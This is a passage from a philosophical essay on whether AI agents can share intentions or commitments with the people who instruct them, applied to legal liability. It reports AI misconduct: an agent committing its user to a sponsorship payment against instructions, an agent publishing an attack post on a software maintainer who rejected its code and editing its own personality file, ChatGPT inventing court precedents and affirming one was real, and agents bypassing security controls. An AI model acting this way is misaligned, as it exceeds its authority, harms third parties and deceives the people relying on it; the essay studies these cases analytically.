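Roboticists can avoid much of this dispute by asking what makes people treat a robot as committed. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) begins with an objection called "But robots can't commit!" A commitment is supposed to hold against tempting alternatives, but a robot that always does what its program ranks highest can't resist a higher-ranked option. If the program ranks keeping commitments highest, the robot seems to be following its program rather than honouring a commitment.

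Michael and Salice leave that question open and turn to the sense of commitment, the feeling of being relied on that Mattei made part of joint guidance. In one of their examples, two factory workers have smoked together every afternoon for years, and one feels let down when the other doesn't appear. In another, a man picks up a ball while tidying up, his dog bounds over, and he feels he owes it a game of fetch, though he would deny having made the dog any commitment. Michael and Salice think people could feel the same way about robots. For instance, a patient might take pills more regularly because a robot nurse expected it, and a rescue worker might be more willing to rely on a robot that seemed committed to helping.

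*Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) describes what a robot museum guide would have to do. It would ask the visitor to follow and check that they did. If the visitor fell behind, it would stop, look back and perhaps go over to ask whether everything was all right. If the visitor called "Wait for me!", it would apologise and slow down. The researchers had not yet built this system when they wrote the paper.

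Gilbert's evidence for joint commitment includes much of this behaviour, such as Queenie's "Sorry!" to Rom. But an engineer could program the guide to apologise without giving it any idea of standing. Its apology would then be weak evidence of a joint commitment, although it may keep the visit going just as well.

*The fruits of our labour* reports an experiment on what produces this sense of commitment. Participants did a drumming task with one partner who adapted to their timing and another who didn't. They could then press a key repeatedly to charge batteries for each partner. Those who believed the partners could adapt pressed about 256 times for the adaptive one and 203 for the other. Among those who believed the partners couldn't adapt, the gap was much smaller, about 235 against 217. People seem to work harder for a partner who makes an effort to fit in with them, and they partly excuse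 one who can't. A user who thinks an AI agent can't help ignoring her replies may feel less let down by it than she would by Theo. But the key presses don't show that participants thought they owed their partners anything.

A joint commitment would require more than this feeling. In *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, Salice and Michael (2017) point out that a joint commitment involves the idea of a group, so people would have to see themselves as belonging to a group with the robot.

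Making an agent seem committed can also be dangerous. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity, and that the risk of harm arises when there appears to be shared planning without the mutual commitment that real cooperation needs. If Mara feels that the agent is committed to removing the notice, she may not look at the page until noon. That would be reasonable with Theo, who would probably phone if something went wrong. With the agent, waiting is reasonable only to the extent that it has reliably reported problems in the past.

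### When only one side is bound

In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel suggest that some dealings with AI systems fall between using a tool and interacting socially, and they explore the idea of "asymmetric" joint action, in which human and machine act together on unequal terms. On Gilbert's theory, though, a joint commitment can't be asymmetric, because neither party is committed unless both are. If the agent can't be committed, Mara isn't jointly committed either, however strongly she feels that she is.

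Other kinds of commitment can bind just one party. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems often define a commitment as a relation in which one party owes another an action once some condition holds. Wei and colleagues use this definition, and it describes most delegated work quite well. The agent owes Mara the edit, but she can release it from that obligation just by saying so, and she owes it nothing in return. If she forgets to check the page, she may let down her employer, but it would be strange to say she had let down the agent.

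Gilbert allows people to agree that one of them may leave whenever she likes, but two walkers with that understanding still owe each other something while the walk lasts, such as keeping to a pace that suits both. If Mara owes the agent nothing even while they are working, she has no joint commitment with it, and her freedom to leave can't be explained as a special understanding of this kind.

### The company as the party

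If the agent can't owe Mara anything, perhaps the company behind it does. Lange (2026) considers this possibility for AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers, in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika, and users found that the companions they had known for months had turned "cold" and "distant". They could complain to the companion, but it hadn't made the change. Lange says that such products lead users to commit themselves while nobody inside the interaction has the matching obligations.

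He thinks the company does have obligations, because it designed the product to make people rely on it. But those obligations don't put the company in the companion's place. He compares the arrangement to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano supplies. Cyrano is responsible for the words, but Roxane addresses Christian, and writing the lines doesn't make the relationship Cyrano's.

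The same reasoning applies to Mara, though less is at stake. The company that trained her agent has never heard of the notice, so it can't have expressed readiness to help take it down. It might have authorised the agent to speak for it, as a shop authorises an assistant to promise delivery on Friday. The company would then owe Mara a working service, and she would owe it payment. But these would be separate obligations, as in an exchange of promises, and the company still wouldn't share her goal of having the notice down by nine. Her own employer is a better candidate if it runs the agent, since it wants the notice gone. But then any joint commitment would be between Mara and the people she works with, and the agent would be their means of carrying it out.

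Löhr denies that a robot's duties are really its owner's. If a robot oversalts the soup, he says, it can explain that it meant to add water later, whereas the company can only send an engineer to explain the algorithm. This case shows that people ask the robot and the company different questions, but it doesn't show that the robot owes them an answer. A satnav, for example, can display the reason for a detour, which its maker couldn't give, but it has no duties to the driver.

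Sometimes there may be no company to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent might keep running after its owner dies, or that shell companies might hide who controls it, and suggests that it could then be useful to hold the AI system itself accountable. This would give people someone or something to pursue when things go wrong, but it wouldn't make the system a party to anything it had not understood.

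Companies can also replace the model that agreed. Suppose one model writes "Yes, let's" in the evening, and the provider switches the agent to a new model overnight. If a new employee took over from Theo, Mara would have to ask the newcomer whether he was willing to do the work. The new model just processes the old log, which contains the reply. This may be enough for an intention, since the written plan can still guide the work. It is more of a problem for a joint commitment, which depends on who agreed to it.

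## Requests, delegation and cooperation without shared intention

Someone who hires a plumber to fix a dripping tap doesn't usually share an intention with the plumber. They don't plan the repair together, and the plumber may not care about the tap, but nobody would say that the drip stopped by luck. So even if an AI agent can't share an intention with Mara or be jointly committed with her, it doesn't follow that she got her result by a deviant route. The AI agent may have removed the notice because she asked, or they may have acted together in a less demanding sense than Bratman's or Gilbert's.

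### Acting on a demand

Suppose smugglers pay a man to drive a car across a border and don't tell him about the goods hidden in its doors. He does it for the fee. "To get the goods across" is still a good answer to why the car crossed the border, although the driver never had that purpose. The smugglers did, and they asked him because they knew he would probably agree. The philosopher Lusson calls this vicarious action. One person acts in response to a demand from another, who knew the demand was likely to succeed, so the second person's purposes help to explain the act.

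The driver must intend to take the car where the smugglers told him, but he needn't share their intention or even know about it. Similarly, Theo could remove the notice because Mara asked him to, without having an opinion about whether it should go, and her purpose would help explain what he did. If the buzz of her message merely woke him, her purpose wouldn't explain what he did next, because he wouldn't be responding to anything she asked.

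Requiring the maker of a demand to know that it is likely to succeed may be too strict for requests in general. A hitchhiker who expects most drivers to ignore him still gets a lift because he asked for one. But some similar requirement is needed to connect the purpose to the act. If the smugglers had asked as a joke and the driver had taken them seriously, the car would not have crossed the border in order to move the goods.

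An instructed AI agent fits this pattern well. It removes the notice in response to Mara's request, and she usually has some idea of how often such requests succeed. If AI agents have no intentions, the removal isn't strictly an action, even a vicarious one. But her purpose would still explain it, much as it would explain why a timer she had set went off.

The idea is more informative when an AI agent receives instructions from several people. Suppose Mara's agent finds an old instruction in the site's files to wipe everything, and follows it. Her request started the work and the notice is gone, but her purposes don't explain the wipe, because the agent was following someone else's instruction. In the case of the borrowed password, her purposes explain why Theo removed the notice but not why he used a login she would have told him to leave alone.

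### Acting in someone's name

Sometimes a delegate's act also counts as an act of the person or group they act for. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) gives examples. When a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation files for bankruptcy, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. But when smugglers pay someone to drive across the border, the smugglers don't count as driving across it.

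Ludwig explains proxy agency by the roles people assign. A spokesperson speaks for a company only because people collectively accept that she does. She also has to use her own agency in the role, so if she talked in her sleep at a press conference, she would not be announcing anything. A proxy therefore needs intentions. Garcia-Godinez (2026) likewise bases the responsibility of both proxies and their principals on intentional participation.

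Deleting text from a website doesn't normally require a proxy, since the text is gone no matter who deletes it. But the notice was also a false statement made on the firm's behalf, and taking it down withdraws that statement. If Theo's job includes keeping the site accurate, the firm withdraws the statement through him. The firm could withdraw it through an AI agent as its proxy only if people accepted the agent in that role and the agent had the agency the role requires.

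The firm may not need a proxy. A ticket machine can issue a valid ticket for a railway because people accept what it prints, though nobody thinks the machine represents the railway as a lawyer would. If the AI agent emails customers to say that orders are still open, that email could commit Mara's employer in the same way.

Even when the proxy is human, the proxy's act can count as the principal's without matching what the principal intended. If a spokesperson misreads her notes and announces the wrong price, the company may have to honour that price.

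### Following a plan without caring about it

Some philosophers think that people can act jointly, and not just at one another's request, without sharing an intention. Shapiro (2014), in *Massively Shared Agency*, is interested in large groups whose members are often "alienated", meaning that they aren't committed to the group's goals. A clerk may process forms for a ministry whose policy she despises, for example. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, discusses this account and contrasts it with his own. On Shapiro's account, as he describes it, people act together when they meet these conditions:

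- They do what a plan requires, and someone designed that plan.
- Each is committed to their own role in it.
- The plan explains why they do what it requires.

Suppose Mara approves a plan under which the AI agent will edit two pages and she will check them. On this account, it matters whether the agent is committed to its own part, but not whether it cares about the notice. The many complaints about AI agents that depart from approved plans give some reason to doubt that commitment.

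Salomone-Sehr removes the requirement that participants be committed to their roles, and also the requirement that someone design the plan. On his account, people act together if and only if they meet two conditions:

1. Their activities conform to a common plan.
2. The plan figures in an explanation of why their activities jointly conform to it.

He models a plan as a triple ⟨*A*, *G*, *h*⟩, where *A* is a set of actions, *G* a set of purposes, and *h* a function representing how the actions depend on one another. In Mara's plan, *A* contains the agent's edits and her check, *G* contains the purpose of having the notice gone by nine, and *h* makes the check depend on the edits. The word "jointly" in the second condition excludes coincidences. If two people each happen to form the plan that they both jump at the same moment, and both jump, the plan explains each jump but not why the two jumps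 happen together.

Salomone-Sehr's main example is a ballet company. A choreographer decides everything, and each dancer intends only to perform their own steps. One is so narcissistic that he would happily perform alone if the others didn't turn up. The dancers still perform together, although they share no intention to do so. Salomone-Sehr also includes a dancer who believes he is dancing a solo because the choreographer has hidden the others from him, though he places such cases at the margins of shared agency.

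Deviance can occur even on this minimal account. In another of his examples, a mother plans for her two children to share the housework by each cleaning their own room. Before she can tell them, she mentions the plan to their father. He is not interested in sharing the housework, but the plan gives him the idea of making the older child clean his room as a punishment. The younger child copies everything her brother does, so she cleans hers too. The mother's plan caused both children to do what it required, but they were not carrying it out.

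To exclude such cases, Salomone-Sehr adds two conditions for plans that someone makes for others. The plan must include its own role in getting people to conform to it, and it must play that role in the way it specifies. These conditions resemble Armstrong's proposal that events must follow the agent's practical reasoning, and they have the same weakness, because plans leave a lot out. Mara's plan is for the AI agent to read her message and act on it, so the conditions exclude the wipe that followed someone else's old instruction, but they don't settle the case of the borrowed password.

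The account requires very little of the intermediary. Each contribution must be intentional under some description, so the AI agent might need only to intend to delete a certain line of text. But an account this permissive also seems to cover the version in which Mara tricks Theo. He intentionally presses the key, as her plan requires, and her plan explains why he does so exactly as it stipulates. The account therefore implies that they removed the notice together, even though he thinks he is starting a backup.

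Salomone-Sehr wants a concept this broad to help criticise oppressive arrangements, such as one in which a wife's housework supports her husband's career under a plan that she didn't make and may not have noticed. The breadth is useful for that purpose, but less useful for deciding whether an AI agent is Mara's partner, because the account also counts people she has duped as acting together with her.

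### Goals without a common plan

Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia require even less. In their 2023 account, which Salomone-Sehr compares with his own, people act together if their actions have a "collective goal". A collective goal requires an outcome and some state, structure or situation that helps to coordinate the actions in a way likely to produce it. A log that Mara and the AI agent both update could coordinate their actions. Salomone-Sehr objects that the link between the coordinating structure and the actions could be too loose to exclude deviant chains, though he allows that the account may not be meant to be causal.

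Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, also questions whether people must plan around each other's plans, as they do on Bratman's account. He contrasts such "interconnected" planning with parallel planning, in which each person plans everyone's actions as if for a single agent. If Mara and the AI agent both know the situation and want the notice gone, each might separately work out that the agent should edit and she should check. The agent would then need to include her actions in its plan, but it wouldn't need to represent her intentions.

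This would avoid Tiehen's objection that language models can't have intentions about mental states. But it would work only if Mara and the agent arrived at compatible plans, and the agent may not know something she takes for granted. If it plans for her to check at nine and she plans to check at noon, their actions won't fit together, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, keeps much more of Bratman's structure. He asks whether creatures that can't plan far ahead, such as small children, can still act together, and he designs a series of imaginary creatures to find out. One of them has beliefs and desires but no intentions of Bratman's kind. Slightly simplified, two such creatures act together in doing J when:

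1. Each truly believes that both are doing J.
2. Each most desires that both do J, partly because both desire to, and that each do so if and only if the other does.
3. Each most desires to respond to the other's desires and actions as they continue.
4. Each most desires that neither do anything incompatible with what the other most desires.
5. They all truly believe that these conditions hold, that the others believe it, and so on.

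The creatures must also act on these desires for as long as the activity lasts. Because desires can change easily, Asarnow adds "volitions", decisions to act now or very soon. Two of Bratman's planners might happen to meet on Fifth Avenue, walk together for six blocks and part. Asarnow concludes that the creatures can do the same, so they share agency if the planners do.

Many AI agents can write long plans and carry them out, but Asarnow shows that this ability is unnecessary for acting jointly. His conditions do require having desires and understanding other minds, and it is less clear that AI agents do either. His argument therefore does little to show that AI agents can act jointly. It also covers only brief, spontaneous activities, so it would apply better to a session in which Mara and the AI agent correct a page line by line than to a job arranged the evening before.

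### Joint tasks for robots

Some philosophers have proposed accounts specifically for machines. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, starts from a definition he developed for people. When A does *x* and B does *y* in a given situation, their actions are a joint action if and only if:

1. A does *x* intentionally, and B does *y* intentionally.
2. A does *x* if and only if A believes that B has done, is doing or will do *y*, and B does *y* if and only if B believes the same of A and *x*.
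3. A does *x* in order to realise an end, and B does *y* in order to realise the same end.
4. A and B mutually and truly believe that each has done, is doing or will do their part.
5. They mutually and truly believe that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

Miller calls the end in condition 3 a collective end, which requires more than two people having the same end. In his example, two soldiers fire at an armed drone that each wants to destroy. They have no collective end, because either could destroy it alone and so neither soldier's end depends on the other's.

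The drone case suggests a way to separate joint action from action on request. Mara can't edit the website, so her end depends on Theo. But once he has read her message, he can remove the notice without her, and his end need not depend on hers. They have no collective end if she only asks, but they do if they are trying to ensure that the notice is gone and that someone has checked, because then each needs the other's contribution.

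To apply the definition to machines, Miller describes two men who lift a piano onto a truck together. Two robots could do the same, adjusting to each other as they lift, or a man could do it with a robot. In the mixed case, having the piano on the truck would realise the man's end and fulfil the robot's function. Miller calls this a joint task, which is analogous to joint action but isn't strictly joint action, because the robot has a function rather than an end.

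He draws the distinction because, in his view, existing robots don't have beliefs or intentions, and people choose their ultimate functions for them. He also thinks they can't recognise moral considerations, so they can't hold roles that carry moral rights and duties, such as that of a police officer. He leaves aside what future robots might do.

His argument about ends is less convincing for AI agents than for robots that lift pianos. He says that institutions pursue vague ends, such as winning a war, which people must keep making more specific as circumstances change, and that robots can take part in this only as instruments. But suppose Mara tells an AI agent to "sort out the notice" after the owner has extended the deadline. The agent makes a vague end more specific, in a small way, when it works out whether to delete the notice or change its date, and what to do about a copy on another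 page. Mara still chose the original end, but employers choose ends for their employees too. An employee can refuse the end or resign, and that is probably a more important difference than who interprets the instructions.

### Grades of partnership

In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) distinguish four kinds of interaction. The first three differ in whether the human and the machine share a goal and whether people have fully anticipated what the machine might do. The fourth, social partnership, depends instead on what the partners are.

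| Kind of interaction | Do they share a goal? | Have people anticipated what the machine might do? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Fully or partly | A virus scanner pauses when the user needs the computer's memory |
| Collaboration | Yes, one the human sets | Fully | A robot assists with healthcare |
| Cooperation | Yes, one the human sets | Not fully | A robot explores an unknown planet by methods it has learned |
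| Social partnership | Not decisive | Not decisive | Two conscious people work together |

In one thought experiment, a planetary robot takes a winding route through the shade of a mountain, even though it runs on solar power. When scientists on Earth try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that this isn't the best route, and they let it carry on. Months later, they discover unknown energy fields in the sunlit area that would have drained its power. The robot has helped them find something they couldn't have anticipated, though only they understand what the discovery means.

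Schmidt and Loidolt count both collaboration and cooperation as joint action in a basic sense and as weak forms of partnership. They reserve social partnership for conscious beings capable of empathy, and write that even machines that cooperate "remain fundamentally tools serving human purposes". They are less clear about joint commitment. They say in one place that joint action with machines doesn't involve it, but in another that collaboration requires it and that information processing can establish it. They may mean a weaker kind of commitment than Gilbert's.

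Mara's AI agent would count as cooperating, since she sets the goal and nobody has foreseen every step. But it would still count as cooperating if it bypassed a security control to reach the page. The grade shows only that people didn't anticipate the route, not whether they would accept it. The scientists could also have overruled their robot and decided not to, whereas Mara may learn about the route only afterwards, if at all. So whether the result came about as she intended depends on something the grades don't measure.

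### Between tools and partners

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby argue that some interactions with machines are neither tool use nor full joint action. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can predict a thing's behaviour by adopting different "stances". People can adopt the design stance towards an alarm clock, assuming that it will do what its maker designed it to do. They can also adopt the intentional stance towards a person, assuming that the person will act sensibly given their beliefs and desires.

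Strasser and Wilby think that neither the design stance nor the intentional stance suits an AI system in a social interaction. The design stance leaves out how rationally the system pursues its goals, while the intentional stance credits it with too much. They propose an "AI-stance", which treats the system as fully rational about means but unable to compare, evaluate or reconsider ends. A person can then defer to it about how to do something but not about whether it is worth doing.

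They consider this enough for a minimal and asymmetric form of joint action, an idea they model on research into joint action between young children and adults. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, adds that the participants need not share a sense of commitment, and that in the most minimal case only the human has one.

Strasser also raises an objection to her own proposal. A third category between tools and partners will have borderline cases on either side, so it replaces one gap with two. She therefore prefers a scale that runs from tool use, through social interactions with machines, animals and infants, to interactions between adults. The scale avoids sharp boundaries, but it ranks very different abilities along a single line. For example, an AI agent may carry out a written plan, which an infant can't do, without feeling let down when its partner leaves.

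An intermediate category is worth having only if it explains something that "tool" and "partner" do not. Suppose an AI agent bypasses a security control because this is the quickest way to finish a task. We wouldn't expect this of a tool, since hammers and alarm clocks don't find ways around obstacles. Nor would we expect it of a partner if the user would object. The AI-stance explains this behavior better, because something that is good at finding ways to reach a goal but can't question the goal might well use any route that nobody had excluded. It also suggests that users should state their limits, and doing so reduced cheating overall in Kouremetis's tests.

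But the AI-stance exaggerates when it treats AI systems as fully rational about means and completely silent about ends. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes collected a key that opened nothing. Some AI systems also decline requests because of what the user wants to achieve, even if their developers gave them the standards they apply. The useful predictions come from specific claims about what a system can do, and correcting those claims for a particular system improves the predictions whether or not we call it something between a tool and a partner.

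The accounts also disagree less about categories than they appear to. Strasser's minimal joint action, Miller's joint task and Schmidt and Loidolt's cooperation could all describe the same morning's work on the website. In each, a person sets the goal and a machine helps reach it without being a full partner.

Strasser and Wilby differ more from Miller over responsibility. They say their stance would let people assign machines some moral responsibility within a limited domain, whereas Miller denies that robots can bear any. Strasser argues that treating machines as mere tools can leave responsibility gaps, since people sometimes have good excuses for what a machine did and a tool can't be responsible. Such a gap is a reason to want someone to hold responsible, but it isn't evidence that the machine is suitable. If Mara's AI agent deletes another team's files, assigning it part of the blame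 doesn't restore the files or compensate anyone. Strasser and Wilby concede that we have no idea how to punish a machine, and they leave open whether liability insurance could help.

The choice between tool and partner also leaves out intermediaries who are neither, such as a plumber hired to fix a tap, though people have long dealt with them. The plumber chooses his own means, within limits the householder can set, and needn't care about the tap for its own sake. Action on request therefore already describes much of what is distinctive about an instructed AI agent. The main difference is that the plumber has purposes of his own. He wants the fee, as the smugglers' driver did, and can turn the job down if it isn't worth his while, whereas an AI agent may carry out the request without having anything to gain from it.

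## Three recorded outcomes and what the reading changes

### A speaking slot at Davos

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* report from March, describes what the agent did while he slept. It found and texted people connected with the event and, after a long conversation with a Swiss businessman, succeeded. But it had also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

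Heyneman woke up to a place at Davos, which he had intended, and a sponsorship, which he hadn't. A deviant chain has to end in something the person intended, so the question of deviance arises only for the place at Davos. Luck had little to do with that result. Offering to sponsor a conference is probably a fairly reliable way to get a place at it, at least until payment is due, but this route wasn't part of Heyneman's plan.

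If the agent acted on his request, that request explains why it contacted people and negotiated, but not why it promised money, just as Mara's purposes didn't explain why Theo used a colleague's password.

On the joint reading, the subplans fail to mesh, and more plainly than in the password case. Mara could have tolerated Theo's method if she had been less scrupulous. The agent's plan required Heyneman to pay a bill he couldn't pay, so the two plans could not both have succeeded even if he had liked the idea. Mutual responsiveness also failed, because he was asleep and the agent didn't wait for him. Andrew Lee, whose company built the tool, suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but stopping it from sending any without checking first. Heyneman would then have seen the sponsorship before anyone relied on it.

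### An attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, he closed a proposed change because it came from an AI agent. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers had set that task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him and linked to it from the closed proposal.

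The agent also published its own account of the episode, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), which lists the rejection under "Obstacle encountered". The agent searched Shambaugh's past work and found that the project had accepted a 25 percent speed-up from him, while he had closed the agent's 36 percent speed-up. It called this hypocrisy, and the next heading in the account is "Counterattack".

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, propose the fixes to the projects, and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. A file that defined the agent's personality included the lines "Don't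 stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" was added.

Nobody has been able to verify the statement. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. Activity records show that the agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which it was active at regular intervals, day and night. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that software was running by itself at the time, but the records don't establish whether someone had told it to retaliate.

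If the operator is telling the truth, they had no intention to attack Shambaugh for the attack to fulfil. The chain ended far from what they had in mind, but it was not deviant, because a deviant chain reaches an intended result by a strange route, and nobody intended this result. The description also matters, as it did for Davidson's man at the light switch. The operator had asked for blog posts about the agent's work, so they requested the result as a blog post but not as an attack. If the operator did order the attack, then they requested it under that description too, and it came about much as they planned.

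The operator's version of events gives the joint reading little support. The operator wanted the agent to fix bugs, and the agent was trying to contribute fixes, so their goals partly overlapped. But the operator had told the agent not to consult them, which made it unlikely that their detailed plans would mesh and ruled out common knowledge of what the agent was about to publish. The only correction the operator reports, "you should act more professional", came after the post. If an AI agent can act at all, the best fit is the fourth reading, that the attack was the agent's own act and the operator at most set it off.

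### The cases ChatGPT made up

In the third incident, an AI system supplied the material and people acted on it. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. In March 2023, his lawyers replied with a filing that cited nonexistent court decisions. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) penalised two of the lawyers and their firm.

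Steven Schwartz, who did the research, first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He then asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases". The judge writes that "the chatbot complied by making them up". Schwartz said he had assumed ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine". He looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it, but didn't tell the court. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading it for style.

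Schwartz intended to oppose the motion with real precedents. He opposed it, but six of the decisions he cited were fictitious, so this too was mostly a mismatch rather than a case of deviance. It would have been deviant if ChatGPT had invented a name and citation that happened to belong to a genuine decision on the same point, because Schwartz would then have had the precedent he wanted only by luck.

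The request reading fits the chatbot's part well. ChatGPT produced the text because Schwartz asked for it, and in the form he asked for, although the text only resembled case law. On the joint reading, common knowledge is the first condition to fail, because Schwartz thought ChatGPT was finding cases when it was composing them. He also failed to adjust when he had reason to. He kept defending the filing after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases and the court then ordered copies. When he eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist".

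The clearest joint action here was between the two lawyers. They had been colleagues for more than 25 years, and both intended to oppose the motion, with Schwartz writing and LoDuca signing.

### Where the plan broke down

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* discusses the same three incidents and who should be liable when such an interaction causes harm. Yao uses Bratman's conditions as a "diagnostic" to find where an interaction went wrong, without claiming that a person and an AI system ever share an intention. In Yao's analysis, interlocking subplans failed at Davos and common knowledge failed in *Mata*. In the attack on Shambaugh, responsiveness failed when the agent wrote the post, and the other two conditions failed when the agent published it.

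The next step is to classify the interaction. Yao distinguishes three types (pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift) and divides collaborative planning by who follows whose instructions.

| Type of interaction | Who controls what | Legal doctrines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The human controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | A calculator |
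| Collaboration in which the AI follows the human | The human sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | Independent contractors | Davos |
| Collaboration in which the human follows the AI | The AI recommends and the human carries out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | *Mata* |
| Autonomous drift | The AI changes its own subgoals or acts without checking | "Frolic and detour" and strict product liability | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm |

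One incident can pass through several types, so Yao wants courts to classify the harmful step, not the whole incident. They would put four questions to the interaction log, the timestamped record of instructions, outputs and tool use:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
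4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally binding?

A step counts as collaboration if it serves the human's objective, even by unauthorised means, and as drift if it serves a new objective. The fourth question doesn't affect the classification, but it determines whether the agent should have asked first.

The doctrines come from dealings between people. Someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's negligent methods. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, which includes a minor "detour" but not a "frolic", where the employee pursues their own business. Yao finds the most direct legal basis in the American rule on concerted action. Under this rule, a person can be liable for harm done by someone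 else if the two acted on a common design, or if the person knowingly gave the other substantial help in breaching a duty. Substantial help is also enough if the helper breached a duty of their own.

These doctrines work between people partly because the law can also hold the second person liable, such as the contractor for careless work or the employee for the frolic. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao shifts liability towards whoever developed or deployed it. At Davos, that could mean the company that let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step, although Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent spend freely. This may be sensible, but it needs a separate argument, because under the contractor analogy the agent would be liable. The rule on concerted action has the same gap, and Yao doesn't use it to resolve any of the cases.

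The classification of *Mata* is also doubtful. Yao says that in this type of interaction the AI controls the "what" and the human the "how". But Schwartz's first prompt already contained the argument he wanted to make, and ChatGPT supplied material for it. Schwartz therefore had more control over the "what" than this classification suggests, and he accepted ChatGPT's work without checking it.

### A diagnosis without a partner

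Yao says that current AI systems don't form "we-intentions", have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. Yao's only support for this is a citation to a 2004 article, written long before agents like Heyneman's existed.

Even if all three claims are true, they don't show that AI systems can't share intentions. Bratman's account doesn't require a special we-intention or normative commitments, and Mara and Theo seemed to share an intention without common knowledge when Theo's phone died.

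Strasser and Wilby start from the opposite assumption, that some artificial systems can take part in joint action. They reject two familiar arguments against this. Davidson held that nobody can have a single belief or desire without having many related ones. For instance, a person can't intend to pour coffee without understanding that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby object that children would then have to go from having no intentions to having a complete system of attitudes all at once. Searle held that mental states are as biological as digestion. Strasser and Wilby answer that biology may be only one way of producing agency. These replies leave open the possibility that artificial systems can act jointly with people, but they don't show that Heyneman's agent intended to do anything with him.

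If AI systems never meet Bratman's conditions, Yao's diagnostic can't explain what went wrong at Davos, because the conditions would be unmet when an agent books the right flight as well as when one buys a sponsorship. The diagnostic has to measure something that differs between the two cases.

A court can compare what Heyneman planned with what the agent did, and find that the two don't fit, without treating the AI as a partner. In the same way, a singer can be out of time with a backing track even though the track isn't trying to keep time with anyone. The court can also check whether the agent's steps changed when the user's instructions did, which is part of responsiveness. Instead of looking for common knowledge, it can ask what the user was in a position to know.

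This is useful, but it relies less on Bratman than Yao suggests. A lawyer could ask about objectives, permissions and confirmations without a theory of shared agency. The second question is different because the court has to say what the agent was pursuing in order to distinguish a bad means from a new end. Yao hopes to avoid asking what a model "decided", but the attack on Shambaugh shows how hard that question is to avoid.

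Yao thinks the interaction moved towards drift when the agent wrote the post. Rathbun's account supports this only in part. Rathbun describes the rejection as an obstacle and the attack as a response, which suggests that the attack was an unauthorised means of getting code accepted. But the account's list of next steps includes building "a case for AI contributor rights", which the operator had not asked for. The agent wrote the account afterwards, so it is uncertain evidence of what led to the attack.

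### Answering for what a partner does

Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that a person can be fully, though not necessarily solely, to blame for what someone else freely does. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar freely decides to kill him and does. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, with the same chance of killing him. In both cases, Stringer does something under his direct control, intending Mouzone's death, and the death comes about as he foresaw. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame each time.

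Anglo-American criminal law differs, because under its "autonomy doctrine" Omar's free and intentional act breaks the connection between what Stringer did and the death. Blomberg thinks the doctrine may have some justification as legal policy, but that morality has no such rule. He suggests his argument also helps explain joint wrongdoing, since each participant could be fully to blame for the whole, including the parts the others carried out.

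If he is right, then when someone uses an AI agent to do deliberate harm, the choice of reading matters less than it seems. If the operator did order the attack on Shambaugh, they would be equally to blame whether the agent was a tool, a delegate or a partner, because their blame depends on what they intended and foresaw.

In the more likely version of each of the three incidents, nobody set out to cause the harm. Blomberg concentrates on intended wrongdoing, but he thinks it plausible that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing are also responsible for it, though less than fully to blame. The important question is then what precautions the person should have taken. Heyneman left an agent free to make promises overnight, but he had at least given it instructions, which it went against. The operator repeatedly told an agent with its own blog not to ask before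 responding.

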